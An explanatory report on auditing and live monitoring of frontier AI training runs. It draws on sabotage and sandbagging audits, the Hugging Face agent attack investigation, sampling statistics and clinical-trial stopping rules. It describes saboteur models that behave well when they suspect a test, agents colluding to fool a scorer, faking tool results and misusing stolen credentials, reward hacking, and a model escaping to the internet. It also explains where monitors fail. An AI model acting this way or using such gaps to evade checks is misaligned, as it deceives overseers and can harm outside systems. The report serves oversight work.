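The scoring behind these rates is generous, because the agent could name ten candidate behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. A developer given ten suspicions by an auditor would still have a lot of checking to do.

Without the helper model, the three sampling techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The agent often left tools unused, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools that pushed models towards honesty misled the agent, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated them. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did.

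Examining a model's activations requires its parameters, enough computing to run it with the measuring tools attached, and considerable work to make the output readable. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that examine activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of the tools helped the agent find a model that was biased against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but the agent found it in 15 of 16 with two of the techniques that needed only the model's text.

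The agent also failed to interpret a good clue. One model faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to the tests, and a sparse autoencoder picked up patterns in it related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and did not work out what the model was doing.

The way a model had been trained affected the success rate more than most of the tools did. The investigator's average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on descriptions of their behaviour and less strongly against confessing, and 22.2% on models trained on example conversations and more strongly against confessing. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real hidden fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by brief extra training may be easier to find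 than faults that emerge by themselves. However, their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might use the tools better.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could find models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors could compare a suspect model with a weak model they trusted, but they were not allowed to work out which original model the suspect came from, because comparing the two would have helped them. Under these conditions, access to the model's inputs and outputs alone was not enough to find the underperforming models. These conditions resemble those of an outside evaluator who receives one unfamiliar model. An auditor of a training run may be able to make the comparison that the game ruled out, if the developer kept checkpoints from before the underperformance began.

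Auditors may also fail without noticing. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) found that when the model deliberately deceived auditors, their audits became less accurate, but they mostly remained as confident as before.

### Why a person still had to read the transcripts

Anthropic tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge blind which models were saboteurs.

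Bowman got all five right, and for each saboteur he estimated a chance above 97% that it was trying to sabotage the company. Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged individual incriminating transcripts from the other two correctly, but the evidence was lost in the overall summary. This can easily happen because a few high scores barely change an average. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 transcripts, raising 20 scores for bad behaviour from 2 to 9 out of 10 would raise the average by less than 0.07. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, which an auditor who receives only averages from a developer cannot do.

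The test was easy in one important respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the next tests use models that conceal their aims and models that notice when they are being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

One of Anthropic's saboteur models showed why a model might behave better when it suspects a test. In a test scenario, an employee pressed it to release another model without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the model considered whether the situation was real or a trap. It reasoned that if this was a trap, refusing would build trust and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, which looked like good behaviour to anyone who couldn't read its reasoning.

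An auditor may need many more tests if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases. If it cannot tell the tests from real use, an auditor who runs 300 tests has about a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the auditor needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance, and if it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tests will reveal the misbehaviour.

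Recent figures suggest that ordinary automated tests are easy to tell from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how well Petri's transcripts pass for real interactions. In audits looking for models that cheat to get a high score, the average "realism win rate" was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when they gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The win rate measures how distinguishable the tests are from real use, but a model being tested may not notice the difference.

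The rate of cheating did not change significantly when the tests became more realistic. The model may never have been adjusting its behaviour, or the new tests may still have been too artificial to make a difference. An auditor who wants realistic tests needs the developer's actual prompts, tools and code as well as the model.

### Searching the training data

Examining the training data has an advantage over testing the model, because the model can change its behaviour in response to the auditor but cannot change the data. The data may also show where a behaviour came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports two methods that METR would like outside investigators to use. In one, an AI model reads the training data and counts how often something resembling the incident occurred. In the other, called an ablation, the investigators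 rerun a stage of training without part of the data.

Counting how often a behaviour appears in the training data requires access to the data, a precise description of what to look for, and enough computing power to process a very large amount of text. It fails if the developer withholds or has deleted the relevant data, or if the description matches the wrong cases. It also can't prove that the data caused the behaviour, since a behaviour may be common in the data but learned from something else. An ablation, which repeats the training stage without the suspect data, can give much stronger evidence, but it requires a checkpoint from before that data was used and enough chips to rerun the stage.

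If the data is unavailable, the model may retain some trace of it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. This method also requires the earlier checkpoint.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

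Reconstruction means using logs and transcripts to work out who did what, when and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this for the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

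The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' message board on Artifactory, with more than 70,000 messages and files spread over 1.2 million entries. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

According to Greenblatt, the investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and supplied the full copy of the board late on the final day. It had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much this search had left out.

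On the second visit, they found a way to check how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler and broader search, which produced 1,196 transcripts for the third visit.

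The investigators repeated the test on the enlarged set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to an agent in the set. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor with two independent records of the same events can use this method to estimate coverage, but it does not measure activity that appears in neither record.

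The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in faking some of the tool results in their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would not have known that part of their evidence was false.

The agents' reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face's analysis had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and The Decoder described the goal as stealing test solutions. In the transcripts, the agents appear to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and the test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, although they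 recognised that it went beyond their assignment. The agents put enormous effort into getting round a check that OpenAI had never switched on, because they expected the scorer to make it.

A team of three could not have read all the material. Reading a transcript of 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, takes 100 hours at an ordinary pace, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

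Some of that analysis was wrong. One reader left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, without making clear that this was deceptive. Estimates also depended on the wording of the instructions. The estimated share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under earlier, looser ones. The investigators checked what they could by hand but say they could not rule out deliberate deception by the readers.

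Interviews need staff who have the time and freedom to talk, and they fail when memories are poor or the developer picks only the people it wants heard. In this case they produced a good lead when one OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in certain situations. That might explain why the agents followed requests on the board so readily, but the investigators could not pursue it because it was outside the agreed scope.

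The investigators disclose other limits. Some agents had also communicated outside the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the server to alter the board fairly easily, although the investigators think a significant change is unlikely. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version of the report. The investigators also say that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

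### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published an account of the questions a thorough investigation of this kind should answer and the access it might need. The August investigation covered roughly half of what the account described.

| What METR listed in July | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | Answered: about 95% of the agents ran the internal model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol |
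| What safeguards were active, and whether the planned fixes would work | Cybersecurity filters were off for the test; the effectiveness of safeguards and fixes was out of scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone and whether they colluded | Answered in detail from transcripts and messages |
| Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
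| Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern | Out of scope |
| Which training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ability to run all the models involved | Not for the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |

OpenAI also asked for one question that was not on METR's list: whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer was that it probably had, because impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. The answer is useful, but this question is also the most likely to shift attention from the model to the test.

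METR said in July that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner than a full one, and by that standard the investigators achieved a great deal in six days. But the only account of how training produced the behaviour is still OpenAI's own, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

### How much an audit entitles anyone to conclude

The last step is to state what the audit could not check. Otherwise, readers may take a report of no problems to mean that none exist. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

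At level 1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions are mainly about a particular system. They might say, for example, that a named model did not show a certain behaviour in the tests they describe. Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level the industry had reached in January 2026 and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally.

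Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's word. Auditors also look at risks across the company, so they can assess how it manages its models as well as how one model performs. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At higher levels, auditors take less for granted and examine the full range of a company's systems, decisions and risks. A level 3 audit could support broad conclusions about a company, but readers would still have to assume that the company had not set out to deceive the auditors. Only a level 4 audit could rule out deception about something important.

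The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It resembled level 2 in its access to raw reasoning and its independent test of completeness, but it covered one incident, not the whole company. It fell far short of level 4 because the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign that this was untrue.

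Better tools for inspecting finished models would not be enough to reach level 4, since a dishonest trainer can in principle plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find. The auditor would also need trustworthy evidence from the run itself, and somebody has to collect it during the run.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If an auditor examines a checkpoint on Monday and the developer resumes training on Tuesday, the auditor's findings still apply to Monday's checkpoint, but the developer may never release that version.

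## Monitoring a training run while it happens

An embedded monitor can keep testing as the model changes, so its findings do not go out of date as an auditor's do. But it can also spend months inside a company and learn little, because a training run produces far more material than a few people can read. And unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a bad sign, they will argue about it when one appears. In November 2026 OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's rules for its own training runs, a proposal by METR and the practice of clinical trials provide most of a monitoring procedure.

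### Before the run

Before the run, the developer files a plan, and the monitor keeps a dated copy. The plan lists the data, the stages of training, the graders, the safeguards, the tests and the results that would make the developer stop. The date matters most because, if a capability jumps halfway through the run and the developer says it expected this, only a document from before the run can show whether it did.

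OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI considers that a distant aim because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a monitor has to ask for a separate plan for pretraining.

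The proposal also calls for a dissent report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team would write it, looking for flaws in the safety case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team would have to reply. An embedded monitor should ask for both documents, since the reply shows which objections the team could answer and which it merely acknowledged.

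The developer next writes down how it expects the loss, test scores, rate of flagged behaviour and daily chip use to change during the run, with a range around each. Without the range, staff can explain away almost any departure as noise. The developer can use small trial models to forecast the loss, but forecasts of cheating or deception will be much rougher, and it should say so in the plan.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is one candidate for such a curve. If the loss is in natural-logarithm units per token, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. In a late-2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other tests, as the basis for capability thresholds. Its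 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A monitor with access to checkpoints can solve this last problem by measuring perplexity on text that it chose and the developer has never seen.

Monitors need to negotiate hardest over access, because one who discovers mid-run that it needs the grading code will probably spend the next week asking for it. METR's alignment assessment proposal of October 2026, which aims to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, sets out what such work requires. Mother Jones quotes METR's standard for independent experiments as access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically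 have". This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

The monitor's access is compared with that of an employee who studies similar questions, so it is both narrower and deeper than the access given to staff in general. Such an employee doesn't need payroll records. But an employee who saw an agent steal a password in a rollout would want to put the model back in the same situation, make the password seem useless, and see whether the model stole it again. That test requires the checkpoint, the simulated environment and chips to run them on, not just transcripts.

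METR also envisaged a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. Thezvi reports that its November arrangement with OpenAI is narrower and centres on one large reinforcement learning run. A single run is a reasonable place to start, but the monitor should state in the first paragraph of its report which runs it did not see.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the developer appoint a liaison to coordinate the work, as companies in other industries do. The monitor also needs to know who runs the data, the graders, the clusters and the safety alerts, and to be able to contact them directly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". The liaison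 can help by booking meetings, but requiring the liaison to approve each conversation would let them control what the monitor hears.

Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that make developers more willing to grant access: document rooms, escorts, personnel screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file a visitor opens. The monitor can also use these logs as an exact record of what it examined, and therefore of its coverage.

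### During the run

The monitor starts with live measurements because they take little effort to collect. It should have read-only access to the same figures the engineers see, including the loss, the average reward, the length of rollouts, the share of tasks solved and the number of chips in use. If the reward climbs while scores on separate tests stay flat, the model may have learned to exploit a grader. The monitor can also ask staff to save readings that would otherwise be lost.

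Software has to do most of the live monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. When one fires, the system passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

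An outside monitor needs this system's alerts, including the ones staff dismissed and their reasons for dismissing them. It also needs permission to plant test cases to see which ones go undetected. It does not need to build a second system like this one.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to see the log of interventions in a training run. A useful entry gives the time, the evidence, the options considered, the change made and the checkpoints before and after it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. The log should also include decisions to continue, because a later auditor would most like to know when staff saw a warning and carried on.

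The monitor tests checkpoints on the schedule set in the plan, and runs extra tests after each significant intervention and before each new stage. Some of the tests stay the same throughout so that their results show how the model changes over the run. The monitor should choose some checkpoints to test without notice and keep its test questions away from the people who assemble the training data.

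A fixed set of tests will still miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It now also uses AI agents that change a task based on how the model responded to the previous version. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

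Every curve is harder to interpret when the model can recognise tests. In How we measure alignment, OpenAI reports that models which often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A monitor therefore can't assume that test results always make a model look better behaved than it is in real use. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking test recognition during training and setting blocking thresholds for it.

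Every day the monitor also reads a random sample of rollouts. It should generate the random numbers itself and draw from the full store, because a sample prepared by the developer reflects how the developer searched for rollouts as much as how the model behaves.

Finally, a monitor attends the meetings where decisions are made. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. An internal advisory group may review those judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Minutes of such meetings usually record the decision but seldom the rejected alternatives that some attendees supported. The monitor should listen and take notes but not vote, because helping to choose a course of action makes it harder to criticise later. Attendance matters more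 when the monitor can't read written discussions. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November, for example, had no access to its internal messaging.

### When the run ends

The closing report compares the run with the plan. It lists each departure from the expected curves, each alarm and how staff resolved it, each intervention, and each access request the developer refused. It gives coverage in numbers, such as how many rollouts the monitor read, how many there were in total, and which weeks the ones it read came from. It also states how common a behaviour could have been without the monitor seeing it.

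The monitor then lists what to preserve. At a minimum, this includes the checkpoints before and after each important intervention, with their optimizer state; the grader versions in use at the time; every rollout used as evidence for a finding; and a random sample of the other rollouts. The random sample is easy to forget, but without it a later auditor cannot work out how common the behaviour was or test a suspicion that nobody had during the run.

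### One generalist, a specialist team or a remote feed

A single generalist who works on site can attend meetings, notice when a team has stopped talking about a problem, and ask questions that specialists think too obvious to ask. This person can also check whether promises and deadlines were kept and who made each decision. But one person cannot read many rollouts, and a generalist may not see that a three-line change to a grader has altered what the model is learning.

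A specialist team can rerun suspicious situations, search rollouts, compare the activations of two checkpoints and read the training code, but it needs more access and staff time from the developer. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers, grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, and white-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. They argue that deeper access makes evaluations more rigorous, so that they miss or exaggerate fewer dangers, but they warn that it also raises the risk of leaks and ties up staff. They were writing about pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities, where an evaluation of more than 20 working days counts as long, so a team that stays for a whole training run places a much larger burden on the developer.

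Charnock and colleagues point out that an interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without handing over the parameters, so remote live access doesn't have to be shallow. A remote team can scan every rollout, hire people who would not move to San Francisco and cover several developers at once. However, the team sees only what the feed contains, and if a cluster is missing from it, they won't hear about it in casual conversation with the developer's staff.

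Specialists matter most for finding rare behaviour in rollouts, and their location hardly matters, but checking whether the developer keeps its promises requires someone on site. With a budget for six people, hiring one or two on-site generalists and four or five specialists with live access to checkpoints and rollouts seems better than hiring six of either. This is a judgement, and the nearest experiments come from clinical research, where researchers have compared on-site visits with remote checks.

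### How much reading is enough

Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction p of rollouts and that the rollouts are independent. The probability that n rollouts contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a monitor needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

At a frequency of one in 10,000, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 rollouts. Six people who each read 200 a day would take 25 working days. If they recognise only half the cases they read, the effective frequency falls to one in 20,000 and they need 50 days. Olmo 3's entire post-training took about nine days.

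Two hundred rollouts a day is also an optimistic assumption. In an eight-hour day it allows 2.4 minutes for each rollout, enough to read roughly 600 words, while a long agent transcript can run to more than a million. The figure is reasonable for short answers to questions, but when agents work for hours, people can read only extracts of the transcripts, and the chance of recognising a case in an extract may be far below a half.

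The same formula gives the upper limit to include in the closing report. If a monitor reads n rollouts and finds nothing, the behaviour's frequency is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After ten days and 12,000 clean rollouts, the limit is one in 4,000. A run of 10 million rollouts could still contain as many as 2,500 cases, so "we found no instances" does not mean that the behaviour was absent from the run.

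Behaviour also changes during training. Suppose the model starts to cheat only in the last fifth of the run, and does so in one rollout in 10,000. If the monitor spreads its 30,000 rollouts evenly over the run, only 6,000 come from that fifth, and the chance of seeing a case drops from 95% to 45%. A live monitor does better if it reads the newest rollouts first and keeps a smaller sample of older ones for comparison.

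Clustering can reduce the chance of detection even more. In reinforcement learning, a model often makes many attempts at the same task, and a fault in the task may lead to cheating in all of them. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is faulty and that the model cheats in a tenth of its attempts at faulty tasks and never elsewhere. The overall frequency is again one in 10,000. A monitor that reads one attempt at each of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing a case. If it instead reads 100 attempts at each of 300 tasks, the same number in total, the chance falls to about 26%, because there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 tasks is faulty. The monitor should therefore sample from as many tasks as possible. Once it finds a case, it should read every attempt at that task.

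Clustering helps a monitor who knows where to look. Suppose a detector flags 1% of rollouts, and these contain 80% of the cases. One in 125 flagged rollouts then contains a case, so reading 375 of them gives a 95% chance of finding one. Six people can do that in a morning. The other 20% of cases are spread across the remaining 99% of rollouts, at about one in 50,000, and the same team would need about 124 days for a 95% chance of finding one. If the detector misses a particular kind of cheating, reading only flagged rollouts will never reveal that. Monitors can therefore spend most of their time on flagged rollouts, as long as they also read some chosen at random.

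In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His objection is strong for rare behaviour in rollouts, at least if people do all the reading, because six people cannot read enough rollouts to find it reliably. It is less convincing for graders, stage reviews and major interventions, which are few enough for six people to follow.

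AI readers remove the limit on how many rollouts can be read, but when the behaviour is rare, most of their alarms are false. Suppose a run has a million rollouts and 100 of them contain the behaviour. An AI reader that catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other rollouts produces 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Six people would need more than eight days to check them. If a second, more careful reader cuts the false alarms to 0.1% of the other rollouts without losing any real cases, the same six people can finish in a day. This is why OpenAI uses detectors that need little compute, followed by investigators that need more.

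The 80% detection rate needs checking, given the mistakes that AI readers made in the Hugging Face investigation. A monitor can plant known cases among the real rollouts and count how many the AI reader finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, its true rate on cases of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Planted cases only resemble misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of, so people also have to read a random sample of what the software passed as clean. OpenAI says that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

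### Five looks at the same data

A monitor that reads rollouts has to decide which of the resulting counts justify an alarm. Under the usual statistical test, it would raise one when a result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. That works for a single look at the data, but a monitor checks repeatedly, and each check could produce a false alarm.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). With five looks at accumulating data, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. With 20 looks the chance is about 25%, and a monitor who kept looking forever would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

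Clinical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A large trial often has a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who are independent of the sponsor and see the results during the trial. They need to look early because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a treatment that is harming them. But if they stopped at the first result that passed the ordinary significance test, they would abandon many sound trials and declare many useless drugs effective. So before the first look, they usually adopt a stopping boundary, a threshold for each look that keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%.

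Two designs are common. Stuart Pocock's uses the same strict threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts extremely strict and relaxes as data accumulate. The thresholds for five equally spaced looks, in standard deviations from the expected result, are as follows.

| Look | Ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
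| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the plan for a training run puts the expected share of rollouts with some test tampering at about 2%. The monitor scores 1,000 independent rollouts at each of five checkpoints. After the second checkpoint, the expected count is 40 cases in 2,000 rollouts, with a standard deviation of about 6.3. The monitor finds 56, which is 2.56 standard deviations above the expected count. The ordinary test would have triggered an alarm at 53 cases and Pocock's boundary triggers one at 56, but O'Brien and Fleming's would require 61.

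The better boundary depends on how much is lost by waiting. Trials often use the O'Brien–Fleming design to judge whether a drug works, because stopping early on a lucky result would mislead doctors for years, and they may set a looser boundary for harm. A monitor mostly looks for harm, and going back to a checkpoint loses the least work near the start of a run. This favours a boundary like Pocock's, or a looser one if a false alarm leads only to a closer look.

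Training runs crash, restart and get extended, so monitors can't rely on a fixed schedule of checks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved the equivalent problem for clinical trials in 1983. In their method, the committee decides beforehand how quickly to use up the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm as data come in. It can then change the number and timing of its looks, provided that the results do not influence when it looks. The same method suits a monitor whose third checkpoint arrives a week late.

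Tracking more measurements raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking more often does. A monitor that tests 20 independent measurements once each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The plan should name the few measurements that can trigger a pause and treat an alarm on any other as a reason to investigate.

Some events call for action without any statistics. For example, OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, so one confirmed connection from a training environment to the internet is enough to act on. A statistical boundary is needed for rates, such as how often a model tampers with tests, where some cases are expected and the monitor must judge whether there are too many. Trial committees treat such boundaries as guidance, and also check whether the data are sound and whether other results agree.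 A monitor should do the same before calling for a run to stop.

### Who hears about an alarm

A clinical trial's monitoring committee compares the treatments in closed session, and the sponsor normally receives only a recommendation. This secrecy protects the trial, because doctors who knew that one treatment was ahead might enrol different patients or treat them differently, which would make the remaining results less reliable.

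Part of this carries over to training. Staff can know the general rules for sampling, but they should not know in advance which checkpoints the monitor will test. If staff make the monitor's flags part of the reward, the model may learn to avoid the flags while keeping the behaviour that triggered them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines address a version of this problem. Under them, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade those who monitor it.

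In other respects a training run calls for more openness than a clinical trial, because a model in training could harm outsiders, for example by breaking into another company's systems. Under OpenAI's proposal, investigators of a serious incident would send regular updates inside the company, and employees could apply for the raw transcripts and for samples from the model. Affected third parties would be told as soon as possible, and the public would get the conclusions after the investigation ended. A board-level committee would have access to the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to verify it.

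This leaves a gap for an outsider who finds a problem during the run and thinks the developer is not acting on it. For each type of alarm, the access agreement should name who is told first, how many hours they have to respond, and who is told next if they do not. The last contact should be outside the team that runs the training, and preferably outside the company's management, such as the board committee. For an attack on someone else's systems, the agreement should also let the monitor warn the victim if the developer has not done so by a fixed time.

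### Who may stop the run

Under OpenAI's current rules, people on call make the first decision. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. If the activity probably crosses a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is sensible because it favours stopping when nobody is sure.

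Under the September proposal, a run would also pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority alert by its deadline. OpenAI says a system called the Control Room can now halt further output from a research job's models within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, an agent could continue for about an hour after it was first detected.

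Under the proposal, any senior reviewer could veto starting or continuing a whole run. According to 卜, these reviewers include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. If new evidence, such as a newly found security hole, could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all related runs would take effect. Safety would also count in performance reviews, and a senior leader would be personally accountable for the safety case.

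The three reviewers who hold vetoes will probably make the same mistakes, because they read the same safety case, work for the same chief executive and would all be hurt by a delay. If each had an even chance of recognising a dangerous run and they judged independently, at least one would object 87.5% of the time, but shared mistakes would lower that figure. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them, and they don't apply to other developers.

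None of this gives an outside monitor the power to stop anything. Clinical trial committees usually lack that power too, because they only make recommendations to the sponsor, which decides. The sponsor has reason to follow a recommendation because it agreed to the boundary in advance and would have to explain to regulators and ethics committees why it ignored it. An AI developer that ignored a monitor would not have to give a comparable explanation unless the contract or the law required one.

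At this stage, the monitor should probably have the power to order a short pause, but not a permanent veto. A small outside team doesn't know enough about a developer's systems to run them, and a developer that feared a veto would give the monitor as little access as possible. If an alarm named in the plan goes off, the monitor could order a pause of, say, a day while staff save the evidence and answer in writing. The developer could then resume, but the closing report would include the order, the answer and the name of the person who decided to resume.

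### What a needless stop costs

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own work several times in 2026.

| When | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Failures in internal use that tests had missed | Access to a model for long-running tasks | Until OpenAI had added new tests and monitoring |
| After the Hugging Face attack | The attack | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for jobs that could run code or reach the internet through tools | Varied from job to job |
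| Before 18 August | The attack, and signs that the Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| From 20 September | A model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It later said that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage by suspending training, without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

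These cases give some idea of what a developer loses by stopping a run, but not of how often alarms are false. The September pause followed a real escape from a closed network, and the August one followed a real attack. OpenAI made all of the decisions itself, when it already had evidence of trouble. A monitor with statistical alarms would sometimes stop a run when nothing was wrong.

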